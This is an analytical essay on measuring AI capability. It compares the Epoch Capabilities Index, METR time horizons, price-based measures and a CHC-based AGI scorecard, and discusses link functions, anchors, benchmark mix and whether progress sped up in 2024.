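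The zero is arbitrary, as in the Rasch model, and so is the unit. Ho and colleagues explain that doubling every C and D while halving every α changes none of the predicted scores. They fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, the common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Neither model has a margin of error, because their scores are fixed by definition. The margins for other models apply to their positions relative to these two.

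Other conventions would work equally well. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the index to a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, setting the model Kimi K2.7 at 0 and making ten points equal to one logit, a step that multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Ten points on this index therefore have no particular relation to ten points on Epoch AI's. Fixing two models' scores also doesn't determine the rest. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses the same values of 130 and 150 but gets different scores for other models, partly because it includes more benchmarks and treats each reasoning setting as a separate test-taker.

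To make the numbers less abstract, Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* converts them back into expected benchmark scores. The 2025 data behind it also show why equal steps are hard to see directly:

| Model | ECI | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 7% | 1% |
| o1 | about 141 | 73% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 87% | 25% |

Most of the progress on Mock AIME, a benchmark that imitates an American school mathematics competition, came before o1, whereas most of the progress on FrontierMath came afterwards. The index makes the two steps roughly equal, at 11 and 9 points. This requires a rule for converting a rise in benchmark score into points of capability.

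### Where the equal steps come from

That rule is the link function, the curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Epoch AI uses the logistic curve, the usual choice in educational testing. It is symmetrical, so going from 27% to 50% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%.

Other curves are also reasonable. Suppose a model can solve a problem in several ways and needs only one of them to work. If the number of working approaches follows a Poisson distribution with mean exp(C − D), the chance that at least one works is 1 − exp(−exp(C − D)). This is the complementary log-log curve, which approaches 100% faster than it leaves 0%. Now suppose instead that any single error spoils the answer, and that the number of errors follows a Poisson distribution with mean exp(−(C − D)). The chance of making none is exp(−exp(−(C − D))). This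 is the log-log curve, which leaves 0% faster than it approaches 100%.

With every slope set to 1, the three curves give these gains in capability:

| Link function | 27% to 50% | 50% to 73% | 27% to 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.99 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 0.64 | 1.91 |
| Log-log | 0.64 | 0.79 | 2.33 |

Under the logistic curve, the gap from 27% to 88% is 3.0 times the gap from 27% to 50%. Under the complementary log-log curve it is about 2.4 times, and under the log-log curve about 3.7 times. The choice of curve can also reverse a claim about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. If models released a year apart score 27%, 50% and 73%, progress is steady under the logistic curve, slows by about a fifth under the complementary log-log curve, and speeds up by about a quarter under the log-log curve.

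An evaluator with several benchmarks can try to find out which curve is right. Suppose two models score 27% and 50% on a hard benchmark, and the weaker one scores 50% on an easier benchmark. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the stronger model should score 73% on the easier benchmark under the logistic curve and 78% under the complementary log-log curve. But a difference of five percentage points is within the noise of many benchmarks. And if the slopes can vary, the logistic curve can also give 78% with a slightly steeper slope for the easier benchmark.

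The index also assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, which the evaluator can only shift and stretch. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the data would no longer determine a unit. An evaluator could, for example, cube every capability score and redraw each benchmark's curve to give the same benchmark scores as before. The curves would fit the data exactly as well, but the gaps between models would change. It is not obvious why score should relate to ability in the same way for chess puzzles, science questions and office work. Epoch AI's benchmark scores tend to follow rough S-shapes, but the data are too sparse to establish that the shapes are identical.

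The index can still show that one gap is much larger than another. Almost any plausible S-shaped link function will put GPT-4 much further from GPT-5 than two versions of GPT-5 are from each other, since GPT-4 does far worse on many benchmarks. But the index can't reliably support a claim that one year's gain was 20% bigger than the previous year's, because the choice of link function alone can produce a difference of that size.

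### What varying slopes cost

In the Rasch model, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, so the unit has a definite meaning. In the Epoch index, each additional point multiplies the odds by about 1.23 on ARC-AGI and 1.08 on WeirdML, so the meaning of a point depends on the benchmark.

Varying slopes can also change which benchmark is harder. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%, so ARC-AGI is harder for the weaker model and WeirdML is harder for the stronger one. This reversal violates a condition of additive conjoint measurement (the method that derives equal steps from order alone), so no sum of ability and easiness can reproduce the order of the scores.

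If the slopes and the logistic shape are right, the index still has equal intervals, but it is no longer independent of the choice of tests. A benchmark with a steep slope has more influence on the scores of models near its difficulty level. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally noisy, a gain of one percentage point on ARC-AGI raises the estimate for a model near 145 about 2.6 times as much as the same gain on WeirdML. This extra weight is sensible if ARC-AGI indicates general ability more clearly, but less so if developers happened to train for it.

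An evaluator could fit a Rasch model to only the benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, but this would discard much of the data, which is already incomplete because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. The resulting unit would still describe the odds of success on benchmark questions rather than ability in general.

### Working time as a unit

METR, a research non-profit, rates AI systems in human working time rather than an abstract unit. A system's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the three stages of METR's method and then proposes improvements.

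METR assembled 228 software tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier, and timed software engineers on them, usually with about four attempts per task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

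Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times without help. METR records whether each attempt succeeded and ignores how long the system took. Finally, it fits a curve that relates success to task length *t*:

ln(odds of success) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *a* reflects the system's ability and *b* is how fast its chances of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

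Suppose *b* is about 0.69, so that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A system with a 50% horizon of four hours then completes two-hour tasks 67% of the time and one-hour tasks 80% of the time, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If all systems share the same *b*, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for each of them. METR's original method gave each system its own *b*, so one system could have a longer 50% horizon than another but a shorter 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed METR's earlier finding that a shared *b* usually predicts new results better than separate values do.

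The tasks limit how long a horizon the scale can measure. The longest take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to add longer ones. Human attempts at a month-long task would be expensive, and many would fail. As a system's horizon approaches 30 hours, few tasks are still hard for it, so its estimated horizon depends on a few results and on the assumed curve. The public chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

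### Why one chart is straight and the other curves upward

AI progress looks like a fairly straight line on a chart of the Epoch index, but like an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons in hours. The difference comes mainly from how Epoch AI and METR present similar estimates.

If *h* is a system's 50% horizon, METR's formula is the same as

success rate = σ(*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

This is Epoch AI's formula with log₂ *h* as the capability, log₂ *t* as the difficulty and *b* as the slope. Epoch AI publishes the capability itself, while METR converts it into hours by raising 2 to that power. If capability rises by three units a year, a chart of capability is a straight line, while a chart of hours is an exponential curve, with the horizon growing eightfold every year. METR often plots the hours on a logarithmic axis, which makes the curve a straight line again.

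The measures also agree closely in practice. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both. On the remaining models, the capability scores explained 85% of the variance in the log horizons. The relationship they found was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

so a fixed gain in C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. On the current scale, Epoch AI says that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling when the index was launched.

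Critics of horizon charts argue that treating the horizon as an amount of capability gives absurd results. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this gain of 426 minutes would be a greater advance than all earlier AI research combined, which had raised the horizon from zero to 293 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is a more ordinary 1.3 doublings, compared with about 6.2 doublings from GPT-4, whose horizon was around 4 minutes, to Opus 4.5.

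Shortening every horizon by the same factor, because real work is messier than METR's tasks, doesn't change how the gains compare. If every horizon is really a tenth as long, the latest gain is still larger than all the earlier gains combined. Someone who defends hours as the unit would need a nonlinear correction, such as a logarithm, to avoid this conclusion.

But the conclusion is less absurd for some tasks than for others. If each doubling of task length halves the odds, as in the example above, the three horizons imply these success rates:

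| Task length | GPT-4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12% | 91% | 96% |
| 5 hours | 1% | 49% | 71% |
| 40 hours | 0.2% | 11% | 23% |

Nearly all the progress for a user with half-hour tasks had happened by Opus 4.5. For a user with 40-hour tasks, Opus 4.6 added more to the success rate than all previous models together (12 percentage points against 11), assuming the curve holds beyond the longest tasks METR has. Both users are right about the facts, but different units suit different interests. Hours are a natural unit for studying very long tasks, and the logarithm of hours suits someone interested in the odds of success at every length.

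Critics also suggest that the trend may be exponential mainly because the time humans need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Suppose a technician is looking for a fault that depends on a particular combination of switches. Each additional switch doubles the number of combinations and the time she needs to check them. An AI system that learns to handle one more switch each year will have a horizon that doubles every year, although its progress in switches is steady. Psychologists who model how long people take to answer test questions often assume a similar relationship between time and difficulty.

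This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the steady measure is the true one. Progress is steady if we count switches and exponential if we count combinations, and both counts are accurate. The example shows that the unit depends on which people METR times. If a more experienced group were twice as fast on every task, all the horizons would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. If experience helped more on long tasks than on short ones, the doubling time would change too, even with the same AI systems.

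### Checking whether hours match difficulty

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(*t*) in the formula with a flexible curve, the same for every system, that could bend to fit the data. In a more elaborate version, each task also had its own difficulty, so two one-hour tasks could differ.

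The flexible curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 25 minutes were hardly harder for AI systems than tasks that take people 3 minutes. A system could therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with a fairly small improvement, but needed a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so they look the same on METR's logarithmic chart.

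To check that the extra flexibility wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both of their versions did better than the straight-line method on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the flat region is a reason to reinterpret an early part of the trend but not to revise the latest horizons.

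Nguyen and Fithian use the term "capability anchoring" for any scale that expresses ability through an outside quantity such as human time. They propose five questions for judging one, which amount to the following:

1. Are the tasks representative of the real work that the score is supposed to reflect?
2. Can one ability per system and one difficulty per task, combined by the chosen formula, describe the results well?
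3. Does the outside quantity have a clear and relevant meaning that is the same for every task, and have evaluators measured it accurately?
4. Does it predict which tasks AI systems find difficult?
5. Do equal steps in it correspond to equal steps in difficulty over the whole range?

They assume that the questions about the tasks, the formula and the meaning of human time have favourable answers, and test only prediction and equal steps. Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole, despite the flat region, but less well elsewhere. METR's researchers found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding. Mertens and colleagues, whom Nguyen and Fithian also cite, found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers could still calculate a horizon in hours for such work, but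 it would mean little.

Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate version estimates each system's ability directly, without converting it into time. Surprisingly, after a change of zero and unit, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. So METR's trend may be a good record of ability on its tasks, measured by the odds of success, even where the figures in minutes are inaccurate.

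### What the developers of these scales claim

Epoch AI says that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves, but describes the scale as "linear". In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about, including METR's time horizons, need not be linear in ECI.

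This statement is careful, and it is correct under the formula's assumptions. On any one benchmark, a rise from 100 to 110 multiplies the odds of success by the same factor as a rise from 140 to 150. But no benchmark measures both rises well. School arithmetic problems distinguish models around 100, while distinguishing models around 150 takes research-level mathematics. The claim that the two rises are equal therefore relies on a chain of overlapping benchmarks and on the assumption that they all follow the same curve. It may be roughly true, but "impressive" suggests a judgement that people could make without the index, and Epoch AI has not shown that their judgements would agree with it.

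Ho and colleagues suggest a more modest way to read the score, by comparison with familiar models. On their scale, o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They concede that this is less helpful for future systems, since few people can clearly picture "two more GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". METR has warned that a horizon measured on fairly tidy software tasks does not translate directly into other kinds of work, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can replace a person for a working day.

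The best defence of both measures is that a forecaster may not need equal intervals. If one forecaster extends a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon and another extends an exponential curve through the hours, they will predict the same horizon for next year and the same success rates on tasks of every length. They could disagree about whether capability is "really" growing linearly or exponentially and still agree on every result that anyone will observe. If the trend has been regular and the predictions are accurate, the score is adequate for forecasting.

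Some evidence supports this defence. Ho and colleagues' index explained 85% of the variance in log horizons for the models they had held back, while the median for single benchmarks was 62%. Their index did not include METR's tasks, so the agreement did not result from including them. (METR's horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, which makes later agreement slightly less informative.) But the held-back models were chosen at random from the same period as the others, so the result is better evidence that the index carries over to another measure than that it predicts how future models will perform.

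The defence also depends on choosing a form of the score in which the trend continues. Suppose horizons in three successive years are 1, 2 and 4 hours. One forecaster expects them to keep doubling. Another notices that the yearly gains were 1 hour and then 2, and expects gains of 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours to follow. Both forecasts fit the past exactly, but after four more years the first gives 64 hours and the second 22. An interval scale would not settle which is right, since a steady trend in true capability could also break. The forecasters need a longer record or some understanding of what drives the trend.

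When Ho and colleagues converted their index projection for October 2028 into a time horizon, they got 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A moderate range on the index became a more than tenfold range in working time. Because METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, nobody can currently check whether a system has reached even the bottom of that range.

### Money

Money is another possible unit. It has the advantage of forming a ratio scale, and most people care more about wages and output than about points on an index. An evaluator could ask how much customers would pay for a new model instead of the old one, or how much it would cost to hire people for the work the model completes.

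But a model's dollar value also depends on things other than its ability. If a competitor releases an equally good model for free, the first model's price may collapse even though its ability hasn't changed. A small improvement can be worth a lot if it makes a system reliable enough to work unsupervised. Firms may have to reorganize before a large improvement is worth much. Dollars are therefore a good unit for AI's economic effects but an unreliable one for capability. Forecasters interested in employment or revenue would do better to predict those directly than to convert them from a score, since they can at least check the answer.

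## What happens to an index when a new kind of ability appears

An index built from existing benchmarks could cope with a new ability quite easily if that ability depended on the ones the benchmarks already measure. Forecasters could then use a model's scores on those benchmarks to predict roughly when the new ability would appear. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provides the best evidence that this can happen, even for some abilities that researchers had called emergent.

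### Forecasting emergent abilities from older tests

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families (one kind of model in several sizes) on eight standard benchmarks. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation. The lines differed between families because some developers got more capability out of the same computation.

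To forecast results on a new task, they calculated one number for each model,

*P* = β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + *c*

where *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the model's scores on the three components, and assumed that its accuracy on the task was about σ(*P*). They chose the weights β and the constant *c* to fit the results of weaker models, then used the same values to predict the stronger ones.

They tried this on four BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2, and held back the other 30. Too many of the 47 were already nearly perfect at arithmetic, which would have made those forecasts trivial, so for the arithmetic tasks they cut the computation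 limit to a quarter and dropped a set of school maths problems from the eight benchmarks.

Accuracy on these tasks followed smooth S-shaped curves. Ruan and colleagues could often forecast where a curve would rise by using only models that did slightly better than chance, with much smaller errors than forecasts based on training computation. They got this result without giving partial credit. Their graphs also included so many models that they had few of the wide gaps that can make a climb look sudden.

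A researcher who already knows how the held-back models performed may unintentionally choose a method that fits those models. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts were still accurate. In a separate test, they predicted GPT-4's overall scores on two collections of agent tasks from the scores of much weaker models. Agent tasks require a model to take many actions in a row. Programming skill contributed heavily to both predictions.

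These results are good evidence that people can forecast some emergent abilities. They are weaker evidence for a single index, because the weights differ from task to task. Two models with the same general score could therefore get different forecasts for multiplication and for Persian. The method also works only if some weak models have begun to succeed on the test. If all 47 models had scored zero, any curve that started to rise after the strongest one would have fitted the data equally well.

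The method also needs a nearly complete table of scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) points out that less than 5% of the benchmark scores were missing from Ruan and colleagues' data. The paper analyses a larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, in which 76.7% of the scores are missing. Some of these benchmarks have results for only two models, too few to estimate three weights and a constant. A benchmark for a newly noticed ability will usually start out with similarly few results.

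### One new test and one successful model

Suppose an evaluator introduces a benchmark on breaking into computer networks. Every earlier model scores 0, and one new model scores 60%. Under Epoch AI's formula, α(C − D) is then about 0.41 for the new model, since σ(0.41) is 60%. If other benchmarks put the model's capability C at 160, the result would fit a slope α of 0.1 with a difficulty D of 156, a slope of 0.5 with a difficulty of 159.2, or a slope of 2 with a difficulty of 159.8.

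The zeros rule out the shallow slopes. Suppose the best earlier model is at 150, and treat a score of 0 as an expected score below 1%. To go from 1% to 60% on the logistic curve, the slope times the gap in capability has to be at least 5. With a gap of 10 points, the slope must be at least 0.5, which is more than twice as steep as ARC-AGI's. If the evaluator instead assumed ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the gap would have to be at least 24 points, and the new model would belong at 174 or higher. The evaluator therefore can't tell from these results whether the new model made a huge advance or an ordinary one on an unusually steep test.

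Epoch AI estimates slopes from the data, so its method can fit these results by giving the benchmark a steep slope and leaving the model's score near 160. A very strong result on a new test may therefore hardly change the index. How far the model's score moves depends on the method's prior assumptions about slopes and on how many other benchmark results the model has.

Results from later models would help determine the slope. A model at 155 should score about 11% if the slope is 0.5 and almost zero if it is 2. A model at 162 should score about 80% if the slope is 0.5 and 99% if it is 2. But the evaluator has to wait until other models at those levels have taken the test, and by then the ability may no longer be new.

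There may also be no slope that fits. If another developer's model is at 165 and scores 0 on the hacking test, general capability can't explain both results, and the statistical procedure will treat the discrepancy as error. An evaluator looking for new abilities should examine those errors, as Ho and colleagues did for two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Such errors are fairly small for well-established tests: for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the general score explained 81% of the variance on average. That average doesn't cover new tests, because they have few scores.

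Ho and colleagues also think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, which makes it hard to estimate where the curve will rise.

### Linking old tests to new ones

Evaluators place a new test on the scale using models that have also taken older tests. Each time another such model takes the new test, the scores of models that nobody has retested can change. Suppose results from one such model put a hard test's difficulty at 3, so a newer model that scores 50% on it has a capability of 3. An evaluator then gives the hard test to another model, which has a capability of 2 based on other tests, and it scores 50%. This result alone would put the test's difficulty at 2. If the two estimates count equally, the difficulty becomes 2.5, and the newer model's capability falls from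 3 to 2.5.

Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 does not prevent other models' scores from changing when a benchmark is added. If the new benchmark widens the estimated gap between those two models, the same gap between two other models will span fewer points. A forecaster who predicts that some model will reach 180 by a certain date should therefore say which version of the index she means.

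Evaluators can make a scale more stable by choosing anchors, which are benchmarks whose difficulties and slopes they estimate first and then hold fixed while estimating the rest. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used anchors to build a capability scale for 782 models. To qualify, a benchmark needed at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and at least ten from later models, and the later scores had to have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. Ten of the 64 benchmarks qualified. Zhu fixed these ten first so that a recent benchmark with only a few scores couldn't distort the connection between old and new models.

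However, a fault in an anchor affects everything measured against it. One common fault is contamination, which happens when a model's training data include the test questions. Zhu was able to test nine of the ten anchors, and on six of them, models of equal estimated capability scored differently depending on their release year. Contamination could produce this pattern, but so could a change in what developers train their models to do. When Zhu rebuilt the scale without those six anchors, the models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998.

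### How the mix of tests can change the trend

A general score weights each ability according to which tests are in the data. Suppose knowledge improves by 10 units a year and reasoning by 20. If the early benchmarks mostly test knowledge, so that the score is 80% knowledge and 20% reasoning, the score rises by 12 units a year. If later benchmarks reverse those weights, it rises by 18. The score now rises 50% faster because reasoning has more weight, even though neither ability is improving any faster than before.

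The mix of tests in the Epoch index has changed considerably as it has grown from 38 benchmarks to 59. People write benchmarks that are difficult but not impossible for recent models, so the additions are not a random sample of possible tests. The index also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, although every model's answers would be the same.

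### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Ho and colleagues checked whether progress had changed speed by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the best models and estimating from the data where the lines met. They met in April 2024. The best score rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast and just below the doubling they had set as their threshold.

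Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. If a forecaster starts with even odds that progress has sped up, and the method never misses a real acceleration, a positive result would raise her probability only to about 72%. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend using the method to find possible accelerations that deserve further study.

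Other measures partly support them. METR found that time horizons had been doubling about every 7 months and might have started doubling every 4 months in 2024, or 1.75 times as fast. Epoch AI found a similar break in a group of maths benchmarks, though not in WeirdML. Reasoning models are a plausible cause, since every model that set a record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was one. The estimated break comes several months before the first of these models, but its date is probably imprecise.

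Critics of the index suggest that the new tests caused the break. At about the same time, evaluators introduced many benchmarks of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. The axis may therefore have shifted towards the abilities that were improving fastest. Krakauer's evidence that the general factor weakened during 2024 fits this explanation, though his samples were small.

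The critics also point out that the newer benchmarks are steeper, on average about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones in one analysis. The index allows for different slopes, so steeper tests need not create an acceleration, but they would if the method underestimated their slopes. Suppose two models are 5 points apart and a new benchmark has a slope of 0.4. If the method estimates the slope at 0.2, it will place the models 10 points apart to explain the same scores. Ho and colleagues penalize large parameter values to prevent extreme estimates, which could cause the method to underestimate steep slopes. When the critics removed the penalty, the newer benchmarks came out about twice as steep as the older ones.

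METR's results may not independently confirm the acceleration, because its tasks also change along the scale. The shortest tasks are single actions, while longer ones require many correct steps and so tend to separate models more sharply. If the leading models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones in 2024, their horizons could have seemed to accelerate for the same reason. Scores on WeirdML, where the mix of tests could not change, did not accelerate, as the critics would expect. But WeirdML is only one benchmark and may not measure whatever improved.

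An evaluator could distinguish the two explanations by running the same benchmarks on the leading models of every year from 2023 on, including old models that nobody had tried on the newer tests. If progress really sped up, the break should appear in both the newer tests and the older ones that are not yet saturated. If the mix of tests caused the apparent speed-up, progress should be steady within each set but faster on the newer tests. Some old models may no longer be available, and others will score zero on the newer tests.

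Separate scores for each subject would help too, and Epoch AI publishes them for maths and software engineering. If both subjects sped up, a shift of emphasis from one to the other could not explain it, although steeper tests within each subject still could. My reading of the evidence depends on these missing tests, but a real acceleration in reasoning tasks seems likely, while the figure of 1.95 is much less certain.

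The size of the acceleration affects any study that measures gaps between models in index points. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in academic papers with the best public model at the time. The median paper's models were 10.45 ECI points behind, and the gap was widening by 4.07 points a year. If the index's yearly gain doubled, the gap would double even if papers always tested models exactly one year old. So if part of the 2024 acceleration came from the index's tests, part of the widening did too.

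### New products in a price index

Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation. A price index compares what the same goods cost at two dates, but a new product has no earlier price. Suppose a new kind of phone costs £500 in its first year and £450 in its second. A statistician can leave it out of the index until the second year, then include its 10% fall in price and multiply that year's overall change by the changes for earlier years. This method, called chaining, requires no guess about the past, but it ignores whatever people gained when the phone first became available.

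The alternative is to estimate the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the phone, and use that as its earlier price. Suppose 1,000 people buy it at £500, and each extra pound would put off one of them. Demand would reach zero at £1,500, so the phone's arrival counts as a price fall from £1,500 to £500. But if each doubling of the price halved the number of buyers, demand would never reach zero, so there would be no such price. Sales at prices near £500 may not be enough to tell which assumption is right.

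When earlier models all score zero on a new AI benchmark, there is a similar gap in the evidence. The logistic curve approaches zero without reaching it, so these models could be slightly or very far below the level where success begins. An evaluator can estimate the size of the jump only from the earlier models' other scores and an assumed curve.

Zhu's study of 21,024 posted prices for language models shows how much an index can miss by following only continuing products. From January 2025 to July 2026, an index that followed each model's own price fell by about 7% a year. Zhu also estimated how price depends on capability, and used this to build what economists call a hedonic index, which tracks the price of a fixed level of capability. That index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

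The two indices differ because new models usually entered at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, and their prices then changed little. Half of the hedonic index's total fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Those improvements could not show up in an index that included a model only once it had a second price.

A hedonic index depends on the distances between models, so it is sensitive to the choice of anchors. Treating the capability estimates as exact, Zhu found that the price of a fixed level of capability fell by about 59% a year with all ten anchors and 32% without the six suspect ones. With the method for handling error that Zhu had chosen in advance, the difference between the two rates was smaller and could have been due to chance.

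The models' average gain in capability, in standard deviations, was nearly the same with and without those anchors, so the comparison is not evidence that AI progress was slower than it seemed. The main change was that the estimated price of an extra unit of capability roughly halved under the first treatment. Conclusions that depend on the distances between scores can therefore change substantially even when the rank correlation is 0.998.

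In an earlier version of the paper, Zhu also mistook a change in the sample for a change in prices. That version included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. Of that month's 242 listings, 233 were new to the data, and the index fell sharply. But among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero, so Zhu ended the revised series in July. Comparing the same models in both months exposed the error. Similarly, running the same benchmarks on models from before and after April 2024 might resolve the dispute about the acceleration.

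### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview looked different on a general index than on a specialized test in April and May 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI progress, read the Epoch index as showing that the model was close to the existing trend. The model was well above the trend on the cyber tasks of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

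An index can barely change even when a model is much better at one new kind of task. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 20 benchmarks, and a model's results on 19 of them imply a capability of 158. If its result on a hacking test implies 180, its overall score will be about 159. That extra point could easily be noise, even though the model is far better at hacking than its other results would suggest. If none of the 20 benchmarks tested hacking, the ability would not affect the index.

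The index result was evidence against a sudden leap across all the abilities it covers, but it could not rule out a leap in one of them. Much could also have changed even though the model was near the trend. If the acceleration of 2024 was real, the later trend rises nearly twice as fast per year as the earlier one.

The cyber result was more useful to people who defend computer networks, because it showed that they might face a more capable attacker than they had expected from the trend. It did not show whether the model had a new kind of ability. A cyber attack can require many steps in a row, so a modest general improvement at each step could look like a breakthrough in hacking.

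To find out which happened, an evaluator could plot earlier models' results on the cyber tasks against their scores on the general index. If Mythos Preview fell on the same curve, general improvement would be enough to explain its result. If it was well above the curve, it probably had some additional skill, and the general index would be a poor guide to the cyber abilities of models like it.

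## Fixing the categories in advance

A general index gives weight to whatever its benchmarks test, and that mix changes as people write new benchmarks. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding which abilities matter before she looks at any scores. Researchers who do so usually start from the psychology of human abilities. AI companies and regulators draw up lists of dangerous abilities, because they want to know when a model needs stronger precautions.

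### An index of human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. They base their list of skills on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed through a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues define ten broad components and give each one 10% of the total:

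| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

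Each component has smaller parts with their own weights. For example, knowledge of history counts for 2% of the total, and moving a mouse pointer quickly counts for 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new information and retain it. Factor analysis can't find an ability that every model lacks. But this index includes memory storage because people have it, so it can record the ability when a model first acquires it.

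The index also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already got full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proved new theorems would get the same 10%. The rise from 27% to 57% combines different kinds of progress. A third of the increase came from sight and hearing, for which GPT-4 had scored zero.

### How weights and averages change the ranking

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every component, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. Rival models usually have different strengths, so their ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose another model matches GPT-5 on eight components, but gets 2% instead of 10% for mathematics and 6% instead of 0% for memory storage. Its total is 55%, two points below GPT-5. If the evaluator lowers the weight of mathematics from 10% to 5% and raises that of memory storage from 10% to 15%, GPT-5 falls to 52% and the rival rises to 57%. The rival takes the lead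 once memory storage counts for more than about 11.4% and mathematics for less than about 8.6%.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasize breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the abilities are divided. They count storing memories and retrieving them as two components, whereas these are a single ability in a list of 16 broad human abilities reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). If the two were merged, leaving nine equally weighted components, GPT-5 would score 61%.

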